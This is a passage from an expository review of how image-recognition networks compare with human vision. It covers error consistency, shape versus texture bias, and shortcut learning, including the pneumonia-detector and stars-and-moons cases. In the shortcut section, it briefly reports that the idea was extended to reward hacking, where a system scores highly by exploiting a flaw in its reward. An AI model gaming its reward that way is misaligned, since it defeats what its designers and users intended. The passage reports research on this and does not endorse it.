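Both predictions held on all five sets, though the margin was small on silhouettes for the first and on cue-conflict images for the second. The evidence is suggestive at best. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs is far more accurate on such images than an ordinary one, and this difference alone lowers κ, so the 0.09 overstates how differently the two networks work. The experiment also doesn't identify any particular shortcut. It does support the view that the training images shape a network's errors at least as much as its architecture does,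 which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding about shape bias.

### How certain are the rankings?

None of these comparisons between individual networks had a margin of error for the final score. Klein and colleagues, whose team included two of the measure's three inventors, calculated one by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this 10,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of these scores shows how much the score depends on which trials happened to be in the experiment.

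The main result of 2021, that people are more consistent with one another than any of the 52 networks is with people, still holds. The ranking of the networks is much less certain, because each network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The ranking can therefore distinguish good networks from bad ones, but not networks with similar scores.

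Brain-Score uses the same human data for part of its ranking. It doesn't store the networks' individual responses, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them from the published scores. CLIP stayed in first place, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. Small differences in the 2020 results call for the same caution. AlexNet scored 0.080 and CORnet-S scored 0.066, which is poor evidence that the older network is more human-like, though it's equally hard to find any sign that CORnet-S's brain-inspired design helped.

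The uncertainty comes mostly from too few trials. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95% range was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and images difficult enough to keep accuracy near 75%. When one observer makes no errors, κ is zero no matter how the other performs, so researchers can't use very easy images to compare observers' errors.

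### Rules for a fair comparison

A precise measurement can still mislead if the experiment treats people and networks differently. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) provides a checklist for such studies. Researchers should isolate the mechanism they want to study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once, and match the experimental conditions as closely as possible. They should also distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are only sufficient, test whether a finding holds beyond the original task, and watch for the assumption that a machine must solve a problem the way a person would.

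The last point is the hardest to follow, as their first case study shows. The task was to decide whether a line in a drawing closes up into a complete outline. People do this by following the line as a whole, and were right 88% of the time. A ResNet-50 retrained on the task scored 99.95%. It also did well with curved lines but fell to near chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, so it may not have learned what a closed outline is. A BagNet given only 33-pixel patches reached almost 90%, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line, a local solution that the task's designers had missed. The ResNet-50 didn't seem to use this solution either, because it got some drawings right that the BagNet got wrong.

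Their second case was judging whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that small networks of up to six layers struggled with this task, but a version with attention did not. They concluded that the task probably requires feedback like that in the brain. Funke and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no feedback, on 28,000 images per problem. It performed well, so the task doesn't require feedback, though feedback may help.

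In the third case, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the objects in them. Cropping slightly further reduced the share of people who named the object by 0.71, but reduced the machines' score by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues inferred that machines lack features critical to human recognition, but they had chosen the crops using people's responses. When Funke and colleagues used a BagNet's responses instead, its score fell by 0.99, which showed that the network also has a sharp limit, but at different crops from people's.

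The Tübingen experiments follow some of these rules better than others. The brief presentation and the noise mask help make the conditions comparable for people and networks. But the networks' answers determined which textures went into the cue-conflict test, which is a milder form of the problem with the crops.

### Are networks models of human vision?

Many vision scientists regard networks as the best available models of how people recognise objects, partly because of their scores on benchmarks like Brain-Score. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that such scores can't support this claim. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock, but their internal mechanisms have nothing in common. To learn whether two systems share a mechanism, researchers have to change one property of the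 image at a time and see whether both systems respond the same way.

Bowers and colleagues give Brain-Score's use of the 2021 Tübingen data as an example. Geirhos and colleagues had varied the images in 17 ways to find out what networks depend on, but Brain-Score averages the results over all 17, which removes that information. For instance, the average hides the split between the five sets and the other twelve. When Bowers and colleagues looked instead at controlled experiments from psychology, they concluded that networks "account for almost no findings".

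In a commentary, Martin Schrimpf, the lead author of Brain-Score, and his co-authors complained that Bowers and colleagues disputed the networks' leading position without producing an alternative, and avoided public benchmarks. Bowers and colleagues concede that the models psychologists have built can't identify objects in natural photographs. The lack of an alternative is a reasonable defence of the claim that networks are the best models, but they may still be poor ones. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), who had both worked on the 2016 study of silhouettes, instead defended networks as a general framework flexible enough to cover many psychological phenomena at once. Another commentary, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), suggested that better data and learning algorithms could solve the networks' problems.

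In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) distinguish statistical models, which only have to predict responses correctly, from mechanistic models, which also have to explain what produces the responses. Networks can currently only be statistical models, because nobody can yet interpret their millions of connections. But a statistical model should at least predict well, and Wichmann and Geirhos call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" for rapid object recognition.

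Wichmann and Geirhos count low error consistency and the weakness with blur among the differences between networks and people. They also cite a study in which unusual viewpoints reduced accuracy from 70–80% to below 20% for most networks, although its researchers had searched for the most damaging views. In an adversarial attack, changing each pixel of a photograph of bananas by at most 1% can make ResNet-50 label it a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change so small could fool a person in this way, but admit that nobody has proved it.

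Neither Bowers and colleagues nor Wichmann and Geirhos think that current networks are adequate models of human vision. They disagree mainly about what would count as progress. For Wichmann and Geirhos, predicting which images people get wrong is a demanding test and worth passing for its own sake. Bowers and colleagues would want to know why the errors matched. They are right to ask, since networks and people could make the same errors using different strategies. Experiments that deliberately vary shape and texture, such as the cue-conflict test, come closer to what Bowers and colleagues want.

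Wichmann and Geirhos add that any answer applies only to the networks of its time, and that vision scientists often test old ones. At a 2022 vision science conference, 13 abstracts mentioned AlexNet, then ten years old, and only five mentioned transformers.

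## Have larger and language-trained models closed the gap with people?

ImageNet-trained networks differed from people in three ways. They lost more accuracy on distorted images, they followed texture when it conflicted with shape, and they made mistakes on different images. Since 2021, models have become much larger, and many now learn from pictures paired with text. The best newer models match or beat people on most distortions, so the first difference has largely disappeared. Some also follow shape as often as people do, although part of that change has little to do with what they learned. Most newer models still make mistakes on different images than people do.

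### Distortions that are new to the model

Older distortion tests such as ImageNet-C were designed for networks trained on clean photographs. Models trained on pictures collected from the web have already seen blur, noise and heavy compression, which are common there. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with distortions like those in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well on the older test because it trained on similar distortions, rather than because it can cope with new ones.

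Li and colleagues, including Brendel and Geirhos, designed six distortions that rarely appear on the web. "Mosaic" rebuilds a photograph from small unrelated pictures of similar colour. "Glitched" shifts horizontal strips and colour channels, and "vertical lines" redraws the image in bent vertical strokes. Two others cover parts of the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with pieces of other images. The last brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the test uses 16 broad categories.

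The evidence that these images are unfamiliar to the models is indirect. Models that scored similarly on ImageNet-C varied widely on LAION-C, and LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was on a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 70 against 40). The distorted images still contain the information needed to recognise the objects. When the researchers trained a large vision transformer on the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on images covered with pieces of other pictures, and from 45% to 81% on mosaics.

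Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in the laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds of the earlier Tübingen experiments, and earned a bonus for good performance. The best of 58 models did about as well as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and far better on the other three distortions. People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Choosing the best performer for each distortion slightly favours the models, since there were three times as many models as people, but this can't explain the large differences. In the 2018 tests, people had been well ahead on most distortions.

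### Shape bias from CLIP to image generators

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision transformer more than five times the size of the previous largest, which had about 4 billion adjustable weights. The new model reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest at the time. Later that year, *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported higher figures for three text-to-image systems, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. The table gives their results, with accuracy and error consistency averaged over the 17 sets of images from the 2021 comparison. The human averages come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

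| Observer | Year of model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 2021 | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one description per class | 2021 | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 2022 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 2022 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
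| People | – | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

CLIP appears twice because it classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of each class, and the result depends on the wording. With one description per class, it had a shape bias of 80%. Combining 80 descriptions lowered this to 57% but made the model much more accurate, with the same network processing the images. Reports of CLIP's shape bias therefore need to specify which descriptions were used.

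Training on text may still make networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that small image networks relied less on texture when language guidance was added to their training. But text is evidently not the only way to raise shape bias, since ViT-22B, trained as an ordinary classifier on 4 billion images, followed shape more often than CLIP did.

### How a picture generator can classify

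Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a picture with a text description as a guide. To use one as a classifier, Jaini and colleagues add noise to the test image and ask the model to restore it once for every class, with the description "A bad photo of a dog", "A bad photo of a clock" and so on. The class whose restoration comes closest to the original image is the answer:

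$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, k, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the test image, $x_t$ the same image with an amount $t$ of noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\tilde{x}$ the restoration for class *k*. The squared difference is averaged over many random draws of noise, and the weight $w_t$ makes the lightly noised versions count most. By Bayes' rule, if all classes are equally likely beforehand, the most probable class is the one that makes the observed image most probable. A small restoration error roughly indicates that this probability is high. Parti, which builds images piece by piece, can compute the probability directly. The method is too slow for practical use because the model has to process the image separately for each class.

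Jaini and colleagues noticed that the restored images usually had almost no texture. They suggested that training on noisy pictures teaches a model to ignore fine detail, which noise obscures, and to rely on the broad structure that remains. Imagen's results fit this explanation. It matched people on blurred images, the one distortion on which no network had come close to them in 2021, but did much worse than people when only fine detail was left. Across all the models, those that did better on blurred images also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59).

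To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78%, but lowered average accuracy from 57% to 43%.

### The same shape bias from a blur filter

Wolff and colleagues, another Tübingen team, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. Imagen had received images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, while most of the networks in the comparison received 224 × 224. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Wolff and colleagues therefore tested an open version of CLIP on shrunk or blurred images, without changing its weights.

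| Images given to the open version of CLIP | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

The blurred version matches the human averages for shape bias and accuracy, and comes closer than Imagen to the human error consistency of 0.43. Blurring also raised the shape bias of almost every other model they tested, including an ordinary ResNet-101, which reached 80% without retraining. They concluded that image size largely explains Imagen's likeness to people and that learning to generate pictures may not be necessary. The older explanation still appears in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which studies networks trained on a mixture of generation and classification and describes generative models as much more inclined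 towards shape than ordinary CNNs.

Shape bias rose from 60% to 96% with no change to the network, so the score depends at least as much on which details reach the network as on what the network has learned about objects. The score had already been criticised for, among other things, ignoring wrong answers, though accuracy fell by only six points here.

Like blurring, the eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing remove fine detail, particularly when a picture appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues found that the best blur closely matched measurements of what people can see in 200 milliseconds, and a filter built from those measurements worked almost as well. The 2018 experiment may therefore have given networks detail that its human participants could barely see. This difference can explain only part of the human preference for shape, because the participants could name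 most of the textures when they saw them alone.

### Telling a model which cue to use

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image, so a user can ask one to attend to the shape. Gavrikov and colleagues tried this with the cue-conflict images and models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and several versions of the open model LLaVA. When the models chose from a list of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. When they wrote a short description instead, the average hardly changed. The CLIP network that many of them use to process images had a shape bias of about 60%. Most of the models scored somewhat higher than that, but all scored well below people.

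They then told the models to identify either the shape or the texture, and used a language model to search for wordings that would push the answers further in each direction. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the wording, with little effect on how often it correctly named either the shape or the texture. Instructions to use texture generally changed the answers more than instructions to use shape. The language model had searched on the test images themselves, so a user should not expect the same range from ordinary prompts.

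People respond to instructions in a similar way. In the original experiment, people told to click on the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%, down from 96%. Like the models, they shifted towards texture but could not fully ignore shape.

The language part of these models also affects how much they rely on shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven models with their own image networks and found that the full models' shape biases ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. In the three models whose probabilities they could examine, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's second choice was usually a category that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Information about both cues seems to reach the language model, which then selects one.

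None of these models is current, and nobody seems to have published a cue-conflict score for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable generation. The gap between models and people in how often they choose shape over texture has clearly narrowed since 2018, and it has disappeared for image generators and blurred CLIP. Its size is unknown for the models that most people now use.

### Do models fail on the same images as people?

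On LAION-C, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks on older images. Li and colleagues inferred that the best models succeed by using strategies that people don't, probably including background cues. They may be right, but the difference in accuracy also limits error consistency here. If a person names 50% of the images correctly and a model names 80%, error consistency can't exceed 0.4.

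Wolff and colleagues worked out this limit for the whole 2021 benchmark. The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%, slightly below the human average. This maximum falls to zero as a model approaches 100% accuracy. Blurring raised CLIP's agreement with people partly by lowering its accuracy to theirs. A model therefore cannot close both gaps completely and also exceed human accuracy by much.

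*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by sorting the Tübingen distortions by how hard people found them. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than chance, so their errors there are weak evidence of how they see. Across the remaining conditions, models trained on images and text were the most consistently similar to people, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agree with each other.

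In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 80 of the Tübingen silhouettes to 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Thirty-four of the models named more silhouettes correctly than people did. Only four reached the error consistency found between two people.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
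| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

ResNet-50's score looks surprisingly good because the researchers used 80 other silhouettes to work out how its features represent each category. In the 2018 test, without those examples, it named 54% of the silhouettes correctly. The chat models received no examples either, but the silhouettes have been public for years and may have been in their training data.

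Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the group of ten participants more than two participants agreed with each other on average, but no more than the most typical participant agreed with the rest. Its successors were about as accurate but much less like people. The test used only 80 images, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain. Athreya and Malladi also found that models that resembled people on one task were hardly more likely to do so on others. When asked which of three photographed objects was the odd one out, Claude Opus 4.6 made the usual human choice 40% of the time, only slightly more often than if it had always picked the same position. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%, while people repeat their own majority choice 86% of the time.

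### Easy pictures that models still get wrong

Recognising a single object among 16 categories is a narrow test, and recent models have more trouble with other simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in words and some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

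Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these visual questions than on text. These figures don't describe ordinary pictures, because the researchers used an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once. Perception was also the largest source of error in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about images, where it accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models, compared with 5% for faulty logic.

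The models fail almost completely at some tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes counting the separate regions of a picture and other tasks that require carefully looking over the whole image. GPT-5.5 solved nine of 85 problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three other models took a face turned towards the viewer as a sign of eye contact, although the eyes were looking to the left. Neither test sets shape against texture, so these failures can't be attributed to texture bias.

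People are not always better than models. *FlowBench* (2026) tests understanding of where objects are after something in the scene has moved. On questions such as which of two objects is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%, though the model and the people answered different selections of questions. People mostly went wrong by failing to account for the movement. When it changed which object was in front, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement.

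## What is a shortcut, and how can one be detected?

The Tübingen researchers and two colleagues in Toronto proposed that texture bias belongs to a much larger family of failures, in which a system learns a rule that works on the data at hand but is not the one its designers wanted (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020). They called such a rule a shortcut. The idea is hard to define precisely but easy to grasp from examples. One network captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and a hiring algorithm favoured men. The researchers extended the idea to reward hacking, in which a system scores highly by exploiting a flaw in its reward.

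### Four nested sets of rules

A trained classifier implements a decision rule, which assigns a class to every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. all possible rules, including useless ones
2. rules that classify the training images correctly
3. rules that also pass an i.i.d. test
4. the intended solution, which passes o.o.d. tests as well

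A rule that fits the training images but fails the i.i.d. test has overfitted, meaning it depends on quirks of those images. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails o.o.d. tests that the intended solution would pass.

Their example is a small network with three fully connected layers, trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape classifies these images perfectly, but so does a rule based on location. So does counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. If stars and moons are equally common and a network follows one of these rules without error, it will score as follows:

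| Rule | Positions and sizes as in training | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | about 50% |

With random positions, half the stars land in a corner where training images had moons, and the location rule gets all of those wrong. The real network did very well on new images when the objects stayed in their usual corners, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved, so it had evidently learned the location rule. Nothing in the training images favoured shape, and in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers, three of the researchers stress that both rules were valid solutions to the problem the network had been set. A CNN would not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

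An o.o.d. test can expose a rule only if the rule depends on something the test changes. Randomising positions reveals the location rule, but a network that counts white pixels would still score perfectly. Real photographs may offer many shortcuts at once, a problem that *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes as overlooked. Geirhos and colleagues require the intended solution to pass "all relevant" o.o.d. tests, but this leaves open which tests are relevant.

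### Generalising in an unintended direction

A network that follows the location rule labels a moon in the top right corner "star", although it has never seen a moon there. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such errors are "neither a failure to learn nor a failure to generalize", since the network does generalise, but in an unintended direction.

Networks trained on photographs do the same. Standard networks label certain abstract patterns of brown curves "guitar" with high certainty, although people see no guitar in them. This may be because the curves resemble a guitar's body or strings.

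Accuracy alone can't tell this kind of failure from guessing. On randomly placed stars and moons, a network that guesses and a network that follows the location rule both score 50%. Their errors differ, though, because the one following the location rule correctly classifies every object in a familiar corner and misclassifies all the others.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

The best-documented case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a CNN on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. They measured its performance by AUC,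 the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure was high partly because the two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital's rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

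A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average nearly three-quarters of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

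These results show only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
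|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between Indiana and the training hospitals clearly widened. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the only thing that had changed was how useful the hospital was for predicting the diagnosis.

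Geirhos and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the classifier made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Some of this may come from other shortcuts, since Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different scanners and had different pneumonia rates. But in Indiana the network's AUC was 0.815, at least as good as the 0.756 and 0.725 of networks trained at only one hospital. The shortcut inflated the network's score at the training hospitals, but the network had also learned something about lungs.

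### Cows on the beach

The evidence for the well-known example of cows is much thinner. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial tagging service gave them. The service labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph taken by the sea, its top five labels included no animal, and for another, the most specific label for the animal was "mammal". Three pictures illustrate the problem well, but they can't measure it or prove that the service relied on grass.

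The main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger. The background at each camera hardly changes, so a network can easily learn it. Beery and colleagues trained a CNN on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the region.

| Pictures | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
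|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. The background probably caused part of the gap, although cropping also makes the animals easier to recognise everywhere. Errors still more than doubled at new locations, so the background doesn't explain all of it. Lighting and camera type also varied between locations. Each location had its own mix of species too, so recognising the place would help a network guess the animal, much as recognising the hospital helped with pneumonia. The experiment did not test whether the network did this.

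To make the classifiers easier to use in new regions, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) later proposed, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, finding the animal with a general detector and then classifying it with a network trained on a smaller set of labelled images. They blamed the worst failures in new regions on unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. A network can't identify a species it wasn't trained on, whichever rule it follows, so a drop in accuracy on an o.o.d. test isn't always a sign of a shortcut.

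### Horses, rats and students

Geirhos and colleagues did not present shortcut learning as new. Statisticians already studied covariate shift, in which the inputs a system receives in use are distributed differently from its training data. Vision researchers had written about dataset bias, the systematic peculiarities that come from how people collect images.

An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Hans responded to slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it. The survey also found that researchers had studied the same subject separately under several names. The 2020 paper's main contribution was to connect this work.

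"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling similar colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the researchers controlled for smell. The story comes from a private communication rather than a published experiment, so it serves only as an illustration.

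The comparison with students involves two invented characters. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has memorised dates and numbers. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob gets the better grade. Education researchers call his approach surface learning. It usually fails when the exam requires an essay. Geirhos and colleagues want o.o.d. tests to expose shortcut learning in networks in the same way.

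Under Morgan's Canon, a rule named after Lloyd Morgan, psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues adapted the rule for machine learning, arguing that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its results. Their essay in The Gradient makes the same point with four trained pigeons, which nobody expected to replace radiologists even though their combined answers classified breast cancer images with 99% accuracy.

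The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who credits a network with understanding. A shortcut also needs evidence before it counts as an adequate explanation, so the rule alone doesn't establish that the network uses one.

### How to look for one

One source of evidence is a strong baseline, a deliberately limited system that can't use the intended features. If it still does well, the test doesn't require those features. BagNets were such a baseline for ImageNet, as was the program that knew only each patient's hospital for pneumonia. In another case, a model answered questions about a film it had never been shown.

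A strong baseline proves that the data contain a shortcut, but a more capable network may not use it, as Funke and colleagues found with closed outlines.

To find out what a network does use, Geirhos and colleagues recommend o.o.d. tests above all else. They give three conditions for a good one:

- The test images must clearly differ in distribution from the training images.
- The test must have a well-defined intended solution. White noise has none, so it is no use for testing a classifier of photographs.
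- Most current models must struggle with it.

The last condition makes a test useful for research, but if researchers keep only the tests that models fail, the results will make models look worse than they generally are. Such tests also go out of date as models improve, so The Gradient essay calls for a "rolling benchmark" that researchers keep making harder.

The paper gives cue-conflict images as an example of a promising o.o.d. test. They easily meet the first condition, a clear distribution shift, and they met the third, being hard for current models, because the CNNs of the time followed texture. It is less clear whether they meet the second, a well-defined intended solution. People nearly always call the cat with elephant skin a cat, but the image is not a photo of a real animal that could confirm their answer.

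Steinmann and colleagues sort newer detection methods into four groups:

- Some methods look for examples that a network learns unusually early or easily, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended rule.
- Others alter the input, for instance by removing fine or coarse detail, and measure the change in the network's performance.
- A third approach is to map which parts of an image influenced the answer and have an expert inspect the maps.
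- Causal methods try to work out from how the data arose which features actually affect the label.

An expert can recognise a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, but has to judge which features are legitimate. Automatic methods instead rely on an assumption about which features are legitimate, and that assumption may be wrong.

### Who decides what was intended?

Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that people usually can't write this solution down for complex problems, which is why they need machine learning. Experiments can show whether a network relies on grass, but calling grass a shortcut also requires a judgement about what the network is for.

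Steinmann and colleagues build this judgement into a formal definition. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and some of the input features, $F_{relevant}$, are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between an input feature $f_i$ and the target is spurious if

$$f_i \notin F_{relevant}$$

A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. If the task is to sort pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds by the birds' characteristics, water in the background is spurious, even though waterbirds are found on water more often. If the task is instead to sort the birds by habitat, the water is relevant and the birds' characteristics are spurious.

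The definition also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, from those that arise only from how the data were collected. The pneumonia case involves both kinds. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines used for people too unwell to be moved. But the program that labelled its X-rays was also more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

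Unlike the 2020 definition, Steinmann and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to fail a test. This matters in a case described by Zech and colleagues, where a network meant to detect a collapsed lung may instead detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because this treatment is common, the network might do well at new hospitals too, yet miss patients who have not been treated. The tube is a shortcut under Steinmann and colleagues' definition regardless of the tests, but under the 2020 definition it counts as one only if the relevant tests include untreated patients.

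Other definitions avoid intentions altogether. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part:

$$z_{spurious} \not\perp y \mid z_{core} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{spurious} \perp y \mid z_{core} \;\text{ in use}$$

Here $y$ is the target and ⊥ means "is independent of". In training, the spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part provides, but in use it adds none. The hospital fits this definition well, because it helped to predict the diagnosis even for X-rays that looked alike. The definition excludes the simplest example of a shortcut, the stars and moons, because shape alone determines the class, so location adds nothing once the shape is known, even in training.

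Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing two features. For each feature, they take pairs of images that differ in that feature but agree in the other, and calculate

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_f - \delta_Y\right]$$

where $\delta_f$ is 1 if the network gives both images the same answer and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_Y$ is 1 if their correct labels are the same and 0 otherwise. The feature with the lower *S* is a shortcut relative to the other, and half the difference is the shortcut bias.

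A network that follows the location rule gives different answers for two stars if one is in a usual star corner and the other is in a usual moon corner. The stars have the same label, so *S* for location is 0 − 1 = −1. The network gives the same answer for a star and a moon in the same corner, although their labels differ, so *S* for shape is 1 − 0 = 1. The shortcut bias is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the maximum. For a network that follows shape, it is 0. Like the cue-conflict test, this measure requires images in which the two features conflict, and the training set contained none.

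They also prove that, if some feature always matches the correct label, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. But their notion of a feature includes any property with as many possible values as there are classes, even the network's own answer, so "shortcut" here means little more than "source of error".

### Is texture a shortcut?

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish between cues outside an object, such as the grass around a cow, and cues that belong to it, such as an elephant's skin. They discuss grass as a shortcut opportunity that the dataset provides, and texture as a problem with how a network combines features. In their view, texture is a real attribute of an object, and the mistake is to treat it as the object's definition while ignoring shape.

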